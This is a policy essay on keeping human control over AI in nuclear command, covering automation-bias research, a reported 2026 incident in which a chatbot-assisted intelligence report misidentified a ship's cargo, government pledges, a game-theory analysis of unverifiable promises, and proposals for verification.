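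Training may reduce automation bias. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a task in which they had to identify a military target. The cadets then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. They were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public in nine countries who were similar in age and education. However, the cadets volunteered, knew they were taking part in a survey and had nothing at stake beyond a few bonus points. An officer deciding whether to report a nuclear attack would be under far greater stress.

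People can also reject a machine that is right. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew overrode it and shot the aircraft down. With a nuclear warning, wrongly dismissing a real attack is less dangerous than wrongly confirming a false one. The country may lose its silo missiles if an officer dismisses a real attack, but its submarines could still retaliate, whereas confirming a false one may start a nuclear war. A human check that leans toward disbelief is therefore still worth having.

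A more recent case shows how an AI error can go unnoticed by several people. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September, describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military planes were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that a special operations analyst had used a chatbot to help write it, and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

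One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", but the claim about a near-war is one person's judgement. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the military called off the operation, that CNN did not say what the ship was really carrying, and that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. If the rest of the account is right, people approved every step and an error from an analyst's chatbot still reached an armed boarding party. People also caught the error, because someone checked where the claim came from.

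A president might not be able to do that. Lin (2025), in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, a presentation to the Pugwash movement of scientists, asked what "in the loop" would mean if the president got all his information from screens driven by GPT. Slovic (2026), in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, warns that deception by AI and by our own minds may make nuclear war inevitable unless states eliminate the weapons. That prediction seems too strong, since people caught the errors in 1983 and 2026, though we can't tell from two successes how often such checks fail.

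Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher's partial answer was to ask for more decision time as well as human responsibility. A declaration by a group of Nobel laureates, quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, similarly calls for longer decision times and a "two-person rule", under which at least two people would take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Extra time helps most when it lets people get independent evidence, such as the radar data that Petrov compared with the satellite warning. It helps much less when lack of time isn't the main problem, as may have been the case with the Israeli strikes based on Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that officers approved strikes within seconds were probably wrong, and that the program's use reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept. If so, giving each officer five minutes might have changed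 little, because the officers would still have applied the same standard.

The two-person rule has a similar limit, because two people who read the same AI-written summary may both approve the same error. For the human check to work, a state needs at least one source of warning that doesn't depend on the same software, and enough time to check that source before anyone has to decide.

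## What governments have promised, and what the promises are worth

The United States, Britain, France and China have all promised some form of human control over nuclear weapons. The promises are in policy papers, summit summaries and one act of Congress, not in a treaty. Their wording determines which of the four steps of a launch (warning, advice, authorisation and execution) a government could automate without breaking its promise.

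### What each government promised before 2026

The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review makes the broadest promise, which is to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. That covers all four steps, but officials still have to judge which actions are critical. They might decide, for instance, that a program discarding faint satellite signals before any officer sees them is routine data processing. The review states one administration's policy, and a later president can replace it without asking Congress.

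Britain and France made a similar promise in July 2022, in a paper they wrote with the United States for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised "human control and involvement" for the actions that inform and execute a decision on nuclear use. The promise also covers all four steps, but it is weaker because an officer who watches a machine and can't stop it is arguably involved. Britain's separate promise of "human political control" covers authorisation and little else.

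Biden and Xi promised less. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes the American summary of their November 2024 meeting, which records agreement on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers only authorisation, and neither president signed a binding text. One strength of the wording is that it isn't limited to AI, so an automatic retaliation system built from 1980s electronics would violate it, as would one built on a language model.

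A month later, Congress passed section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". It also protects the checks that launch crews use to confirm an order is genuine. The section therefore deals mainly with carrying out an order. It assumes the president has authorised the order and does not address the warning and advice that come before it. As law, it is harder to undo than a posture review, but it states a policy and sets no penalty. A bill that Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced in 2023, which Congress did not pass, would have gone further by banning federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

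Russia has published no comparable pledge about AI. Its nuclear doctrine, which President Vladimir Putin revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. But a president who switched on Perimeter during a crisis could claim to have made that decision already, and the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still in operation. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged Russia and China to match the American, British and French commitment. China partly did so that November.

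In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It asked nuclear-armed states to keep human control and oversight of such systems, which could apply to all four steps. About 115 states voted for it, fewer than ten voted against, and more than forty abstained. The United States and Russia voted against it, and most other nuclear-armed states did not support it either. Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so the vote created no legal duty. A no vote is also poor evidence that a government wants to automate a launch. Nuclear-armed states often oppose resolutions in which other countries set terms for their arsenals, and the United States had already made a very similar promise in its own words.

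### The US–China talks of 2026

President Donald Trump received Xi at the White House in September 2026. According to the Chinese account, which Lonergan quotes, the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI, and "AI must be kept under human control". The White House fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI) and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. Neither the Chinese sentence nor the American announcement mentions nuclear weapons.

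Lonergan thinks the Chinese sentence echoes the 2024 statement, but it is weaker than that statement as a promise about nuclear launch. It names no decision and no weapon, so nobody could say which of the four steps it covers. It also concerns only AI, so it would not restrict a simpler automatic system. The American announcement covers none of the steps. It sets up a channel for talking, but Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has made clear which incidents would justify using it.

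Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

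Bessent was more specific after the meeting. He told CNBC that both presidents agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said this meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He did not mention nuclear weapons, but a nuclear strike is clearly a major military operation, so the pledge should cover authorisation and may also cover execution. However, requiring a human to be "involved" is much weaker than requiring a human to approve the operation.

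According to China's state news agency, Xi called on both countries at the meeting to guard against the security risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". The agency's report, which Xiong (2026) edited for republication as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, is compatible with what Bessent described, but it presents Xi's words as an appeal rather than an agreement and doesn't mention military operations. So the most specific promise of 2026 rests on one American official's account. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

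On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration reaffirming that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The full text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the presidents laid out no steps for limiting arsenals or managing the risks.

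Neither the AI dialogue nor the nuclear dialogue has an announced agenda for the other's subject, so someone would have to add AI in nuclear command to one of the two agendas. Officials have had little practice at discussing it. Washington and Beijing last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, a year before the Biden–Xi statement, and China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. Those talks were the most obvious place to settle what "human control" means, but they had stopped by the time the two governments agreed on the phrase.

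### Whether Kissinger and Schmidt brought this about

Governments took several steps that Schmidt and Kissinger had called for, though the timing alone doesn't show that their recommendations were the cause. In March 2021, Schmidt's commission asked for a statement in the next Nuclear Posture Review, and that review included one. The commission also wanted Washington to press Russia and China to follow, which Dean did in 2024. Kissinger and Allison called in 2023 for Biden and Xi to talk about AI, and the two presidents later issued a statement on AI and nuclear weapons.

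The commission could plausibly have influenced the review. It reported to the president and Congress, and the Pentagon officials who wrote the review must at least have known of its recommendation. But the rule was already US policy, so those officials could have written it down without prompting. They also chose wider wording than the commission had proposed, which suggests they did some thinking of their own.

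The case for Kissinger's influence is weaker, since his 2023 essay proposed a conversation and no nuclear rule. He met Xi in Beijing in July 2023, but a chance to raise the subject does not show that he changed a government's position. Biden's officials also had their own reasons to seek a statement that the United States had already made with Britain and France. The order of events alone does not prove influence. That would take testimony from Allison, or from an official who drafted the review or negotiated the 2024 statement, that the recommendation or the essay changed what they did.

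### Whether a promise helps if nobody can check it

The commission wanted the pledges even though it accepted that nobody could verify them. It called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. But it reasoned that each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, which describes an assurance game. Trusting the other player gives each player a reason to hold back in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

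Suppose countries A and B each choose whether to keep a human decision or automate their launch. The numbers below are invented and show only how each country ranks the outcomes, with higher numbers better and A's number first. In the assurance game, both countries like it best when neither automates:

| | B keeps a human decision | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps a human decision** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
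| **A automates** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to keep a human decision, A should do the same, because 4 is better than 3. If A expects B to automate, A should automate too, because 2 is better than 1. So everything depends on what A believes. Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimate, that B keeps a human decision. A's average results are:

Keep a human decision: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*

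Automate: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

The first is larger when *p* is above one half. A promise that raised A's estimate from 40% to 60% would change A's choice, even without an inspection.

Now suppose that automating gives a country an advantage over a rival that hasn't. Perhaps its threats become more believable, as Schwartz and Horowitz's survey experiments tentatively suggest. The only change needed in the table is to raise the result of automating alone from 3 to 5:

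| | B keeps a human decision | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps a human decision** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **A automates** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a true prisoner's dilemma. Automating now gives A an average of 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*, which is always one more than it gets from keeping a human decision. B's promise therefore makes no difference to A's choice, even if A is certain that B is telling the truth. Both countries reason this way and end up with 2 each, when they could have had 4 each.

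The change from one game to the other is gradual. If automating alone is worth 3.5, A needs to be more than two-thirds sure that B will hold back before it does the same. At 3.9 it needs to be about 91% sure, and from 4 upwards no degree of trust is enough. A modest military advantage could spoil an unverified agreement well before the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because governments are rarely that sure of what a rival says about its nuclear forces.

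Even in the assurance game, a promise is weaker evidence than it looks. In the first table, A gains if B keeps a human decision, whatever A plans to do (4 instead of 1, or 3 instead of 2). A government that secretly intended to automate would therefore be just as keen to promise that it wouldn't. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this objection to relying on talk in games like this. B should raise its estimate of the chance that A will keep a human decision only if A would lose something by making the promise or by breaking it.

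An unverifiable promise probably helps a little, mostly when the government making it has critics at home who can hold it to its word. An American official who wanted to automate launches would have to get money and engineers for a project that contradicted section 1638, and any of those engineers could go to Congress or the press. A sentence in a summit summary is a much weaker constraint, and a Chinese official who wanted to automate launches would run far less risk of exposure.

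A country whose submarines guarantee retaliation may prefer to leave the decision to humans even if its rival automates. This seems to be roughly the American position, so Washington gives up nothing by making the promise, and the promise restrains it very little. The promise matters more for a country that fears losing its weapons in a first strike, but such a country is also the most likely to break it.

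Checking helps in both games, but in the prisoner's dilemma it isn't enough. In the first table, A has a reason to hold back if an inspector confirms that B has kept its human crews. In the second, A learns from the same report that automating would give it an especially large advantage. A would hold back only if B could detect the change and respond, for example by automating too, so that A's advantage was short-lived.

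### How a promise could become checkable

Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether software can send the launch order. An inspector at a launch centre might watch two officers turn their keys in a drill. That would prove there is a launch route that goes through the officers, but it wouldn't rule out another that bypasses them. To rule that out, the inspector would need to study the wiring and code of one of the country's most secret networks, and could use that knowledge to attack it. No government is likely to agree to this, so realistic proposals aim for more limited checks.

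Lonergan notes that the September measures have no enforcement or verification mechanism and says they are better judged as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) sets a higher standard by calling for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into "operational safeguards".

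An easy start would be for each government to publish which officer must approve what at each of the four steps. A promise of "human control" is so vague that almost no evidence could contradict it. If a government instead said that two officers must validate every missile warning before it reaches the president, intelligence agencies could test that claim with the methods they already use, since a leaked manual or an intercepted exercise could contradict it.

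Governments could also put part of the safeguard into hardware. A switch that can only be turned by hand, placed in the missile's firing circuit, is far easier to examine than millions of lines of code. Inspectors wouldn't have to see the rest of the weapon. Under New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors counted warheads under covers that hid their design. An inspected switch would safeguard only the execution of a launch, and the host country would have to show that no wire bypassed it, but it would make a fully automatic launch physically harder to arrange.

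In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for the warning step. They agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or showed signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war. Washington and Beijing could add a similar duty to their new incident channel and extend it to false warnings that AI produced or failed to catch. Each side could check some of these reports against its own records, since a country knows when it has launched a test rocket. The reports would also give each government some idea of how well people on the other side were checking the machines. They would have to leave out the technical cause of each false alarm, given Kissinger's worry about teaching a rival.

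The most thorough inspections could be domestic. Congress could replace the policy statement in section 1638 with a spending ban like the one in the 2023 bill, and have auditors with security clearances certify each year that no software can authorise or transmit a launch by itself. The auditors could inspect everything, because nothing they saw would leave the country. Beijing might not believe their certificate, and China has no independent legislature that could issue a convincing one in return. But the certificate would still be worth more than the statements presidents have exchanged so far, because faking it would require many Americans to keep a secret from their own Congress.
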